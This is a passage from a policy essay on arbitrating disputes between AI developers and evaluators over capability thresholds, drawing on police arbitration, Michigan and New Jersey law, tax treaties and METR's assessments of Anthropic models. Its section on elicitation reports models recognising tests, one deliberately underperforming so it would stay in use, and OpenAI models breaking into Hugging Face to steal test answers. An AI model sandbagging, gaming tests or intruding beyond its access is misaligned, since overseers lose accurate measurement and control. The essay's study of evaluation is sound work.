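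Disputes were much rarer when there was no arbitrator and a deadlock left the participants with nothing. They were also rarer when the conventional arbitrator was less predictable, presumably because cautious people would rather settle than gamble. This conflicts with Dickinson's experiment, in which an unpredictable arbitrator made participants more overoptimistic and deadlocks slightly more common. Both effects could be real, with caution encouraging settlement and overoptimism discouraging it. In New Jersey, the share of negotiations that went to arbitration fell as the parties learned what awards looked like, which fits Dickinson's result better, although other things also changed in those years.

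In most of these experiments, both bargainers had the same information. A developer usually knows far more about its model than an evaluator does, so an experiment with unequal information is closer to a dispute over frontier AI. Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, paired 204 students for 1,530 negotiations in which one student had to pay the other. The recipient knew whether her case was strong or weak. The payer knew only that one case in three was strong, and made a single offer. If the recipient refused it, each paid 75 cents and a computer acted as arbitrator.

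Under conventional arbitration, 41 percent of the pairs of students failed to settle. Under final-offer arbitration, the rate depended on when they filed their final offers. When they bargained first and filed only after talks had failed, 56 percent failed to settle. When they filed first and then bargained, 37 percent failed to settle, which is not significantly different from the conventional rate. The late-filing version was harder to think through, and about a third of the payers' offers were too low for even a recipient with a weak case to accept. Filing first gives the less informed payer a clue about the strength of the recipient's case, since a recipient with a weak case has to decide whether to file a modest figure or bluff.

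By default, the American Arbitration Association's final-offer rules already have the parties exchange offers two weeks before the hearing. A statute that used final offers to set thresholds should copy that and leave the two weeks free for talks. The evaluator would then learn something from the developer's filed number about evidence it hasn't seen.

### Does arbitration chill bargaining?

The oldest objections to compulsory arbitration are that parties concede less because they expect an arbitrator to step in (the chilling effect) and that parties who have used arbitration once become more likely to use it again (the dependence effect). New York has the longest record for testing these objections. The state switched its police and firefighters from fact-finding to compulsory conventional arbitration in 1974, and Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues (2009) compared the first three years with 1995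 to 2007 in *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration*.

| | 1974–76 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Police negotiations that reached an impasse | 74% | 40% |
| Firefighter negotiations that reached an impasse | 57% | 28% |
| Police contracts set by an award | 31% | 9% |
| Firefighter contracts set by an award | 26% | 7% |

The early years give the critics some support. After the switch, the probability of an impasse rose by 16 percent, and the parties became about 15 percent more likely to reach the last step of the procedure. But more of them also settled in mediation, so part of the change was only that agreements came later. By 1995, however, fewer than one contract in ten needed an award, and parties resolved more than 70 percent of impasses through mediation or other voluntary means.

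Kochan and colleagues conclude that arbitration had no chilling effect overall, but the figures don't quite establish that. The state never counted how many contracts came up for negotiation each year, so the later percentages rest on an estimate, and a flood destroyed the available records for most of the years in between. Crawford's point also applies. Parties who have watched twenty years of awards can settle on what an arbitrator would give them, so a low rate of awards is not enough to tell whether they were bargaining or copying the expected award. Negotiated and awarded police raises in New York were almost identical from 2001 to 2006, at 3.3 to 3.6 percent, which is consistent with both explanations.

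Arbitration does not seem to have favored the unions. Bloom's *The Effect of Final-Offer Arbitration on the Salaries of Municipal Police Officers* found that arbitrated salaries in New Jersey were not significantly higher or lower than negotiated ones. According to Kochan and colleagues, real police wages rose 5.9 percent between 1990 and 2000 in states with arbitration (excluding New York), and 8.8 percent in states that provided only mediation and fact-finding.

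The argument that arbitration discouraged bargaining in labor disputes applies differently to AI. Labor arbitration replaced the strike, which made deadlock less damaging and so gave the parties less reason to settle. For an AI developer, arbitration would make deadlock worse than it is today, so the developer should concede more. The evaluator is more likely to hold out, because the prospect of a binding award would give it less reason to accept a partial answer to its questions.

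### Does one arbitration lead to the next?

New York's falling rates count against widespread dependence but are not conclusive, because the dependence effect concerns the same parties returning to the procedures. In the last years of fact-finding and the first round of arbitration, reliance on the procedures grew with each round of bargaining, although researchers disagreed about whether this was what earlier scholars had meant by the term. Later, Buffalo's police and firefighters needed an award for nearly every contract, and Syracuse and Rochester were also heavy users. They had used the procedures heavily in the 1970s too. Kochan and colleagues see a link with financial distress, which would explain the repeated use even if the parties had not formed a habit, since a city that can't afford a raise in one round often can't afford one in the next.

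In Ontario, unlike New York, the use of arbitration rose over time, so it doesn't automatically decline as a system gets older. In Chaykowski (2019), *Time to Tweak or Re-boot?*, the yearly share of public-sector settlements that came from arbitration averages about 9 percent for 2001 to 2009 and about 24 percent for 2010 to 2017. The share varied a good deal within the later period, falling from 34.5 percent in 2011 to 17.2 percent in 2013. The overall rise might reflect tighter budgets after the financial crisis or a different mix of contracts, and the figures don't show whether the same employers kept returning to arbitration.

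In *Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* (1998), Bolton and Katok consider cost as one explanation for the overuse of arbitration, and report field evidence that disputes are more frequent when they are cheaper. This is a concern for any procedure designed for AI companies, because fees that matter to a small town, such as New Jersey's arbitrator fee, capped at $10,000, would be negligible to a company planning a release worth billions. The developer's main cost would be delay, and its size would depend on what happens to the model during arbitration.

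Police unions and cities negotiate every two or three years, while a developer and an evaluator might negotiate several times a year. Suppose they have to agree on four models a year. If 9 percent of their negotiations ended in an award, New York's later rate for police, they would need an award about once every three years. At the early rate of 31 percent, they would need more than one a year. Negotiating more often ought to speed up the learning that seems to have brought the rates down in New York and New Jersey. But an award about one model's hacking ability may be a poor guide to the next model's ability to speed up research, whereas a police raise in 1980 is a good guide to one in 1983.

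A persistent dispute seems most likely when its cause remains, as in Buffalo. In frontier AI, the equivalent would be a threshold that nobody can measure well, or a company whose best models are always close to the threshold. An arbitrator could have ruled on both of the 2026 disagreements between Anthropic and METR without removing the cause.

### What happens after an award

New York's system met its main purpose of preventing strikes. In thirty years, no police or firefighter unit outside New York City walked out completely, while the state's teachers, who had no arbitration, struck 33 times. Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on strikes may have done as much to prevent them, together with a state rule that keeps an expired contract in force until a new one replaces it, unless the union strikes.

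The same rule probably made the system slow. With the old pay and benefits guaranteed, neither side had much reason to hurry, and some officers apparently liked receiving their back pay in a lump sum. The average time from the end of a contract to an award grew from 300 days in 1976 to 790 days for police in 2001 to 2006. Since an award could normally cover only two years, most arrived after the contract they set had expired. An AI model could be obsolete after a delay that long. Whichever side benefits from the interim rule will be in no hurry to end the dispute. If the developer may keep selling the model, it will ask for more time to gather evidence, and if the law presumes that the model has crossed the threshold, the evaluator can wait.

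Awards also tend to be cautious. Arbitrators in New York left health insurance and pensions, the hardest problems of the period, largely to the parties, and Kochan and colleagues found them reluctant to try anything new on any issue. In police pay disputes, this caution protects both sides from a bizarre result. But almost every early AI case would require a decision without precedent, and a cautious arbitrator might avoid being the first to declare that a model had crossed a particular threshold. The arbitrator would also have only a handful of other developers for comparison, while a New Jersey arbitrator can look at hundreds of towns.

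The loser of an arbitration still has to carry out the award. In *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance*, Alexandre Mas found that final-offer arbitration rulings influenced how well New Jersey police later did their jobs. According to Kong and colleagues' summary of his results, awards affected both the share of crimes the police solved and the number of crimes reported. Performance seemed to deteriorate when pay fell below what officers regarded as fair. Kong and colleagues also found evidence that local property values moved with arbitration outcomes.

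The officers had legally accepted the award, and no arbitrator could have ordered them to try harder. A developer that lost could similarly do less than its best. It could install the required monitoring but understaff it, or respond slowly to the evaluator's next data request and provide only what it literally asked for. A company might worry more than a police force about being caught, but outsiders would find the quality of a safeguard about as hard to judge as a detective's effort. The evaluator would also need the company's cooperation again within months, when the next model was ready.

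## What changes when the evidence is not a single number?

An arbitrator in a threshold case would have to reach a yes or a no from test scores, trial results and expert opinions that share no common unit. In a police pay case, the arbitrator also hears about different things, such as taxes, prices and neighboring towns, but uses them all to choose one figure, the raise.

### How long a task can the model finish?

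Benchmark scores usually look like the most precise part of the evidence. METR's best-known score, the time horizon, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, records how long they take, and runs the model on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that would take one of those professionals two hours.

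METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The interval for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, was even wider. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She explains that the model could do nearly all of the benchmark's tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long the longest tasks take humans instead of measuring it.

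If a policy set a threshold at 24 hours, a developer and an evaluator could both read METR's result for Mythos Preview correctly and still disagree about whether the model had crossed it. The developer could point out that METR's central figure was 16 hours, and the evaluator could reply that METR had said "at least" 16 hours and that the interval reached 55 hours.

The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 16 hours could become 7 or 37. Taking account of people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10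 percent in every version of the analysis. So a threshold for the pace of progress, like Anthropic's, may be easier to apply to such data than one for the level of ability, provided the errors stay constant over time.

The pace of progress is also hard to measure. Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The estimated pace also depends on the choice of trend line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a reader of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, redrew METR's chart of the company's progress. A single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, fit the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump as the whole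 explanation, but a jump plus a moderate acceleration is harder to exclude. This is only a forum user's quick refit, but a developer's lawyer would certainly bring something like it to a hearing, because 1.63 is below the threshold and METR's estimate was about 2.

### Opinions and trials

Many thresholds concern work that a program can't grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". By then METR had added much longer tasks to its tests, and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical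 arguments less well than people did.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based time horizons with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam relied on time horizons extrapolated from scores on Epoch's index.

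A developer could use this evidence to argue that benchmarks overstate what its model can do. An evaluator could answer that a model may be dangerous long before it can do an employee's job well. Both arguments are reasonable, and which one matters depends on the threshold. Benchmarks are probably a fair guide to hacking ability, because an attacker can check at once whether a break-in worked. They are a much poorer guide to research ability, since a researcher has to choose a direction and wait to see whether it was a good one.

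Thresholds for biological weapons often concern how much a model helps a novice. The direct way to measure this is a trial in which some novices have the model and others don't. Suppose 15 of 25 people complete a laboratory procedure with the model and 10 of 25 complete it without. The model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −7 to 47. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, it would run from about 6 to 34. The larger trial would show that the model helps, but people could still argue about whether the help was "meaningful", the word in OpenAI's threshold.

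Evaluators often have to combine several of these sources. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) used test results and information Anthropic supplied through a questionnaire and a researcher interview. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text, so an arbitrator would want to see the first draft as well.

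A developer can also cite the evaluator's work in support of its own assessment. Anthropic judged the effect of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on its internal research to be "in line with current trends" and said that METR's testing was consistent with this. But if the threshold concerns how steep the trend is, a company whose model is exactly on trend may still have crossed it.

### Did the test draw out full ability?

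A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, which may be more than it does in a test. Evaluators therefore try to get the model to perform at its best, a process called elicitation. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that gives the model its tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set and checks whether the model was allowed enough tokens, the units of text it reads and writes.

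Even a perfect set of test runs needs a rule for interpreting the results. If a model has a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt at a dangerous task, it has about a 74 percent chance of succeeding at least once in six independent attempts. A developer would report that the model usually fails, while an evaluator would report that it can do the task. The evaluator's description is more relevant to misuse by a patient attacker, and the developer's is more relevant to an assistant that has to work for weeks without a serious mistake.

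Human reviewers at METR also check runs in which the model may have cheated, and rescore them if necessary. A run that is discounted for one threshold because of cheating can still be evidence for another. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, the break-in was strong evidence of their ability to hack, although the stolen answers were no evidence of their ability to solve the test.

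The model may also detect that it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning models sometimes change their behavior when this happens. They may concentrate on passing the test, or comply more readily with a harmful request because they expect no real consequences. Either would make a model look more capable or more dangerous than it is in use. A model can also look less capable than it is. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the safety lab Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark recognized its tests, named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, and deliberately underperformed so that Meta would keep it in use.

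So an arbitrator who learns that a model recognized a test doesn't know whether to adjust the score up or down. Reading the model's reasoning may not help either. According to the same post, researchers who looked inside Claude Mythos found that it recognized tests and adjusted its behavior without a trace in its reasoning. The post also reports that METR answered "Uncertain" to Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals, because artificial tests are weaker evidence about a model that can recognize them. That was a sensible answer for a reviewer, but an arbitrator with a deadline would have to rule one way or the other.

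### Why splitting the difference fails

Threshold cases differ from pay disputes, where an arbitrator who splits the difference makes a moderate mistake at worst. If a union adds one percentage point to its pay demand, the award rises by half a point.

Suppose the threshold is twice the old pace of progress, and the developer estimates 1.7 while the evaluator estimates 2.2. An arbitrator who averages them gets 1.95 and finds that the model has not crossed the threshold. If the evaluator had said 2.4, the average would have been 2.05, and the extra 0.2 would have changed the finding even though the evidence was the same. A developer that expected this would submit 1.5, which brings the average back to 1.95, and the evaluator would then need more than 2.5. Each side can always improve its position by responding with a slightly more extreme estimate.

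An arbitrator who mostly trusts their own reading can have the same problem in a close case. Suppose the arbitrator privately estimates the figure at 1.98 and gives that 70 percent of the weight and the average of the two estimates 30 percent. If those estimates are 1.7 and 2.2, the result is 1.971, but raising the higher one to 2.4 makes it 2.001. Close cases are also the most likely to reach an arbitrator, since the parties can usually settle the obvious ones.

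Final-offer arbitration doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, because the only possible offers are "yes" and "no", and neither side can moderate its offer. In a pay dispute, a city can improve its odds by raising its offer from 2 percent to 2.5, but a developer whose answer is "no" can only argue its case better, which it would have done anyway.

### Ruling on a probability

The arbitrator could instead ask how likely it is that the model has crossed the line, and how high that likelihood must be before the safeguards apply. A panel of specialists would form its own estimate rather than average the parties' figures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the panel's best estimate of the pace is 1.9 times the old one, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 0.35. The line is then 0.1 above the best estimate, or 0.29 standard deviations, so the chance that the model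 has crossed it is about 39 percent.

Whether 39 percent is enough depends on the cost of each kind of error. A miss leaves a dangerous model without its safeguards, and a false alarm burdens a developer for nothing. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost R. If p is the chance of a crossing, ruling "not crossed" has an expected cost of p × R, and ruling "crossed" has an expected cost of 1 − p. The panel should therefore apply the safeguards when:

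p > 1 / (1 + R)

If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the ruling should be "crossed" whenever the probability that the model has crossed the line is above 20 percent. If a false alarm does one unit of harm, then at 39 percent the expected harm is about 1.55 units for ruling "not crossed" and about 0.61 for ruling "crossed". The safeguards should therefore apply even though the model has probably not crossed the line.

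This comes close to describing what Anthropic and METR said in 2026. A 39 percent chance could fairly be called "not yet by a factor of 2" if the question is which answer is more likely, or "plausible" if the question is whether to worry. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's policy requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling, but the summary doesn't specify how confident the company must be. Two honest readers could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed, because nobody had settled how sure they needed to be.

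A rule based on probability would also give the developer a reason to share evidence. Suppose the panel applies safeguards when the chance that the model is above the line exceeds 20 percent. If better data left the panel's best estimate at 1.9 but cut the standard deviation to 0.1, that chance would fall to about 16 percent, and the panel would not apply the safeguards. A developer whose model is really below the line is therefore hurt by the panel's uncertainty. A developer that suspects its model is above the line has less reason to share evidence, but the panel could treat its reluctance as a sign that the model is above the line.

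There would still be close cases under this rule. With a standard deviation of 0.35, the cutoff of 20 percent corresponds to a best estimate of about 1.71, so the parties would argue over 1.7 instead of 2.0. They would also argue over the standard deviation. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions, so a panel could easily defend a wider spread than 0.35. But the ruling would be based on the evidence and a stated standard, and would depend less on who had filed the more extreme number.

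### Who decides how bad a miss is?

In the example, the ruling changes when R is about 1.6. Below that, 39 percent is too low to justify the safeguards. A court that used the ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", would in effect set R at 1 and rule for the developer. An evaluator who thought a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm would set the cutoff at 9 percent and find nearly every frontier model above it.

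Technical expertise can't supply this number. A biologist may know how likely a model is to help a novice, but how much delay to accept to avoid a given risk is a political question. If a statute doesn't settle it, whoever hears the case will, perhaps without noticing. Michigan's labor law, for example, lists factors that an arbitration panel must consider, such as the public's welfare, the employer's finances and the pay of comparable employees. But the panel doesn't have to give any of them the most weight, according to Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Compulsory Arbitration in Michigan* (1986). In one case, Detroit showed that it was already taxing at its legal limit, and the panel treated this as one consideration among several. An AI statute that required arbitrators to consider "public safety" and "the burden on the developer" would also leave them to decide R.

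The legislature, or an agency acting for it, should therefore set R before any case arises, probably with different values for different dangers. Bargaining would also work, because R is a term to be agreed rather than a fact to be found. If the developer proposes 1 and the evaluator 10, an arbitrator can reasonably choose 4. Final-offer arbitration would regain its usual advantage, since both sides could moderate their numbers. But the developer and the evaluator shouldn't settle R by themselves, because most of the people whom a miss would harm have no part in the negotiation.

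### How Michigan handles many issues at once

Labor arbitrators rarely get a single question either. A contract covers pay, pensions, holidays, sick leave and discipline, and the law has to specify how the arbitrator may combine them. Michigan's Act 312, adopted in 1969 for police officers and firefighters, at first let arbitrators write their own terms on everything. Critics said this drove the two sides apart, because each expected the arbitrator to seek a middle ground. In 1972 the legislature was divided between keeping this system and making arbitrators choose among final offers on all issues, so it compromised. The panel had to pick one side's last offer on each economic issue but could still write its own terms on non-economic issues.

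The Citizens Research Council of Michigan counted who won each issue in 105 awards from 1982 to 1984. The three years together look like this:

| Issue | Employer won | Union won | Employer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 62 | 50 | 55% |
| Fringe benefits | 74 | 58 | 56% |
| Retirement | 41 | 21 | 66% |
| Cost of living | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| Personal and sick leave | 19 | 22 | 46% |
| Vacation and holidays | 35 | 11 | 76% |
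| Uniform allowance | 17 | 24 | 41% |
| Other economic issues | 29 | 25 | 54% |
| All economic issues | 294 | 221 | 57% |
| Non-economic issues | 25 | 42 | 37% |

The council called the record relatively balanced, but noted that a count of issues doesn't show what the awards cost. A union that wins the uniform allowance but loses on pensions has not broken even. The totals are also consistent with two explanations for the balance. Both sides may have made reasonable offers, or arbitrators who could no longer split the difference on each issue may have split the issues instead, ruling for one side on pay and the other on holidays.

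Negotiators often trade issues like this in contracts, and it does little harm. In a threshold dispute it could be disastrous. Suppose an evaluator says that a model has crossed the thresholds for both hacking and biology. An arbitrator who wants to look fair might find for the evaluator on hacking and for the developer on biology. But the model may have crossed both thresholds. Its skill at hacking has no bearing on whether it can help someone make a pathogen, so ruling against the developer on one is no reason to rule for it on the other.

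Michigan's awards covered between five and six issues on average, but there was no limit, and in 1983 Detroit and its police union brought more than a hundred. The state commission had sometimes refused petitions with too many issues, though without clear legal authority or much consistency, but it accepted this one. A developer's lawyers could also multiply the issues by treating every benchmark, prompt and scoring decision as a separate dispute.

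### One package or many separate choices?

The council discussed a whole-package rule as a remedy for long lists of demands. Wisconsin had used one for years. Each additional demand could get the whole package rejected, so the parties would have a reason to drop minor ones, and nobody would have to define what counts as a single issue. Critics thought the rule was too rigid and worried that an inexperienced party might lose everything because of one clause it didn't realize was unreasonable.

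Packages have another advantage in theory. Suppose a developer and an evaluator disagree about how long to delay a release and how much of a risk report to publish. The developer cares four times as much about the delay as about publication, and the evaluator the reverse. If the arbitrator rules on each issue separately, each becomes a contest of the kind Brams and Merrill analyzed, in which how much a side cares about the issue doesn't affect how hard it pushes. Both sides therefore push equally hard on both issues.

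Under a package rule, the developer can ask for a shorter delay and keep its whole package attractive by giving way on publication. In the simplest version of the model, with an arbitrator who is equally uncertain about both issues and weighs them equally, the developer should depart from the arbitrator's expected view four times as far on delay as on publication. The evaluator should do the reverse. Their offers then show what each side most wants, and the two sides may notice a trade that both prefer to a ruling.

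That is useful when the issues are safeguards and dates, but dangerous when the package also contains the finding on whether the model has crossed the threshold. A developer could combine "not crossed" with generous offers on disclosure and monitoring, while the evaluator combines "crossed" with harsh demands. An arbitrator who thinks the model has crossed the threshold might still prefer the developer's package as a whole, and the official finding would then be wrong.

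### What tax treaties do with a yes-or-no question

Several US tax treaties use final-offer arbitration and separate the two kinds of question. The disputes arise when the tax authorities of two countries both want to tax the same income. If the authorities can't agree, generally within two years, each proposes a resolution. A three-member panel picks one side's figure for each disputed amount, without giving reasons. The ruling sets no precedent, and the taxpayer can reject it.

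Some of these disputes begin with a yes-or-no question. Under a typical treaty, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as an office or a factory. The rules for the 2013 protocols to the treaties with Japan and Spain call this a threshold question. They let each authority take a position on it and propose an amount of profit in case the answer is yes.

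Suppose the United States says that a company has a permanent establishment with $10 million of taxable profit. The other country says that there is no permanent establishment, but that if there is one, its profit is $4 million. If the panel finds no permanent establishment, the United States can't tax the profit at all. If it finds one and thinks the right amount is $6 million, it must choose $4 million as the nearer figure. The United States would have done better to propose $7 million. The rules therefore still give countries a reason to propose moderate amounts, even though the yes-or-no question has no middle position.

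A law on capability thresholds could copy this. The evaluator might say that a model has crossed a threshold and that its release should wait 90 days for new safeguards. The developer might say that the model hasn't crossed it, but that 20 days would be enough if it has. The arbitrator would first rule on whether the model had crossed the threshold. If it had, and the arbitrator thought 45 days was right, the developer would win because 20 is closer to 45 than 90 is. An evaluator that had asked for 60 days would have won instead. Since the number of days matters only if the arbitrator finds that the model crossed the threshold, the developer has no reason to make an extreme offer just because it expects the arbitrator to find that it didn't.

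Tax disputes are easier in one important way, because once the panel has answered the threshold question, only money remains, and a mistake in one case can cancel out a mistake in the next. In AI, a dangerous release and an unnecessary delay don't cancel out. Rulings without reasons would also be a poor choice for AI, because both sides need to learn from early decisions.

The arbitrator should probably not see the offers on safeguards before ruling on whether the threshold was crossed, because a harsh demand could make a finding of "crossed" seem unreasonable. But the two stages can't be entirely separate, because the right cutoff depends on how bad a false alarm is, and lighter safeguards make false alarms less harmful. If the safeguards in the earlier example were half as burdensome, a miss would be eight times as bad as a false alarm instead of four, and the cutoff would fall from 20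 percent to 11 percent. A law could deal with this by setting the cutoff for a standard set of safeguards and letting the parties argue only about the details.

### Can the parties bargain over everything except the fact?

Supporters of the labor model can argue that the yes-or-no question of whether an AI system has crossed a threshold matters less than it seems, because both sides care about the answer only for its consequences. The evaluator wants safeguards and disclosure, and the developer wants an early release. All of these come in degrees, so the two sides could bargain over them without answering the question, much as people settle lawsuits without admitting fault.

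A small example suggests that such deals are possible. Suppose a finding of "crossed" would delay a release by 10 weeks, and both sides think the arbitrator has a 40 percent chance of making it. Arbitration then means an average delay of 4 weeks. If the developer considers the hearing itself as bad as 2 more weeks of delay, it should accept any delay of up to 6 weeks. If the evaluator considers the hearing as bad as losing 1 week of delay, it should accept any delay over 3 weeks. Both sides would therefore prefer a delay between 3 and 6 weeks to arbitration. Michigan's experience also suggests that deals are possible. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan estimated that unions and employers filed about three petitions for every case that went to an award, and they settled the rest themselves.

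The reply is right about disclosure, and the main dispute of 2026 supports it. METR and Anthropic could have negotiated the wording of the public report without agreeing on whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03. Interim safeguards also suit bargaining. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model while it still couldn't rule out that the model was Critical, which shows that a developer can act on a probability before anyone has settled the fact.

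The reply is weaker for the safeguards that follow a finding. A delay of 4 weeks is a reasonable average of 10 and zero, but it is too short if the model has crossed the threshold and wasted if it hasn't. Splitting the difference works tolerably well for safeguards that protect in proportion to their size, such as the share of users whose requests the company monitors, but badly for those that fail completely if they fail at all. For example, protecting half the copies of a model's weights does not make theft half as harmful, because a thief needs only one copy.

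The parties might also strike a bargain at other people's expense. An evaluator that wants access to the next model could accept weak safeguards on this one in return. Michigan's law requires the panel to consider the public's interest when it writes an award, but parties who settle privately don't have to. A law on thresholds could set minimum safeguards for any model with, say, at least a 20 percent chance of having crossed the threshold, and let the parties bargain only over safeguards beyond the minimum. Someone would still have to estimate that chance, so the parties could not avoid the factual question altogether.

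## Who could arbitrate, what could they see, and how fast could they rule?

Anyone who estimates the chance that a model has crossed a threshold must understand frontier models and be independent of the companies that build them. New Jersey can fill an arbitration panel with people who understand police pay and work for neither towns nor unions. Far fewer people could judge a frontier model, and some of them have friends at the companies involved.

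### Striking names or drawing lots

Under New Jersey's first arbitration law, the two sides helped choose their arbitrator. The state commission sent both sides the same seven names. Each side could strike three and ranked the rest, and the commission appointed the remaining candidate with the best combined ranking. Now the commission picks an arbitrator at random from a special panel, according to the State of New Jersey.

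*An Analysis of the Selection of Arbitrators* (Bloom and Cavanagh, 1986) found from past rankings that unions and employers had fairly similar preferences, and that both tended to favor experienced arbitrators. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) found a weakness in having both sides strike and rank names at the same time. A side that expects its opponent to strike a certain candidate can save its own strike for someone else, so it has a reason to guess what the opponent will do instead of answering honestly. The paper proposed that one side shortlist four of the seven names and the other choose from the shortlist. The first side can shortlist its four favorites, and any four names will include at least one of the second side's top four, so neither has to accept any of its three least-preferred candidates. The paper's laboratory experiments also favored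 this method.

Letting each side strike names keeps extreme arbitrators off a case. In the wage disputes that Farber and Bazerman mailed to arbitrators, awards based on the same facts had a standard deviation of about 1.75 percentage points, and picking an arbitrator at random exposes the parties to all of that variation. If the parties instead get seven names, know how each candidate leans and want opposite things, the employer strikes the three most generous, the union strikes the three least generous, and the one in the middle decides. Assuming arbitrators' views follow a normal distribution, this lowers the standard deviation to about 0.8 points, compared with about 1.2 points when there are only three names and one strike each.

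Letting each side strike names from a list of arbitrators would help less in a field with few experts, and in the first cases neither side would know much about how a candidate was likely to rule. A random draw is quicker, and the parties can't manipulate it. But a panel of ten specialists might include one who thinks almost every frontier model is dangerous and one who thinks none is, and a random draw would pick one of them in a fifth of cases. If the agency drew three names and let each side strike one, the parties could keep both of them off the case, and the process would take only a day or two longer.

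### Would the fear of losing work keep arbitrators honest?

A union will reject any arbitrator known for low awards, and a town will reject any known for high ones, so an arbitrator who wants more work has to stay close to what other arbitrators would award. The economist Orley Ashenfelter argued that this makes arbitrators statistically exchangeable, meaning that the parties can't predict which will be more generous. Choosing arbitrators at random removes this incentive, because the parties can no longer reject anyone. New Jersey relies instead on its commission, which decides every three years whether to reappoint each panel member.

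The incentive works best when an arbitrator has many possible clients. If one New Jersey town loses confidence in an arbitrator, hundreds of others remain. If threshold cases came mostly from four developers, an arbitrator whom one of them always struck would lose about a quarter of the available work, and METR might be the opposing party in most of the rest. The parties would also find it hard to tell bias from chance, because an impartial arbitrator hearing evenly balanced cases has a one-in-eight chance of ruling for the developer in three straight cases.

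Even when the incentive works, it rewards arbitrators for agreeing with each other rather than for being accurate. In police pay disputes, that agreement at least makes awards predictable. But an arbitrator who has ruled against AI developers twice in a row might hesitate to do so a third time for fear of seeming to favor the evaluators, even though the first two rulings have no bearing on what the third model can do.

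The greater temptation is probably a job with a developer, which could presumably pay someone able to judge a frontier model far more than hearing a few cases a year. Arbitrators would gain less by pleasing either side if they were salaried, served one long term, and were banned from working for developers or evaluators for some years afterward. But the ban would also discourage some good candidates, who may expect to spend most of their careers at AI companies.

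### What Anthropic lets its evaluators see

The most generous access so far is voluntary. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in the company's offices, on its equipment, with internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic could decline individual requests during the assessment that METR published in November, as Brinsa notes, although METR got more access than it had expected.

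The terms of publication changed quickly. Anthropic had a veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked only from the company's internal risk report, but it removed nothing. Under the newer terms, Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in categories of sensitive information that it defined in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. In its November assessment, METR described this right more broadly, as covering any non-public information. Under either description, the company under review decides what to redact.

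METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data. METR's *Updates* page lists about $71 million in funding commitments from the six months before mid-August, so METR can afford to refuse payment and needs Anthropic more for access than for income.

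The consulting company Accenture depends on Anthropic much more. Anthropic pays it directly to attack the newest models in search of weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a harsh report could upset a company that is both its client and its supplier. Anthropic said in its announcement that the money should come from a common pool or a government, but that neither source existed yet. Stanciuc adds that there are no standards for what such evaluators may see or must report. In Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors often reported false readings.

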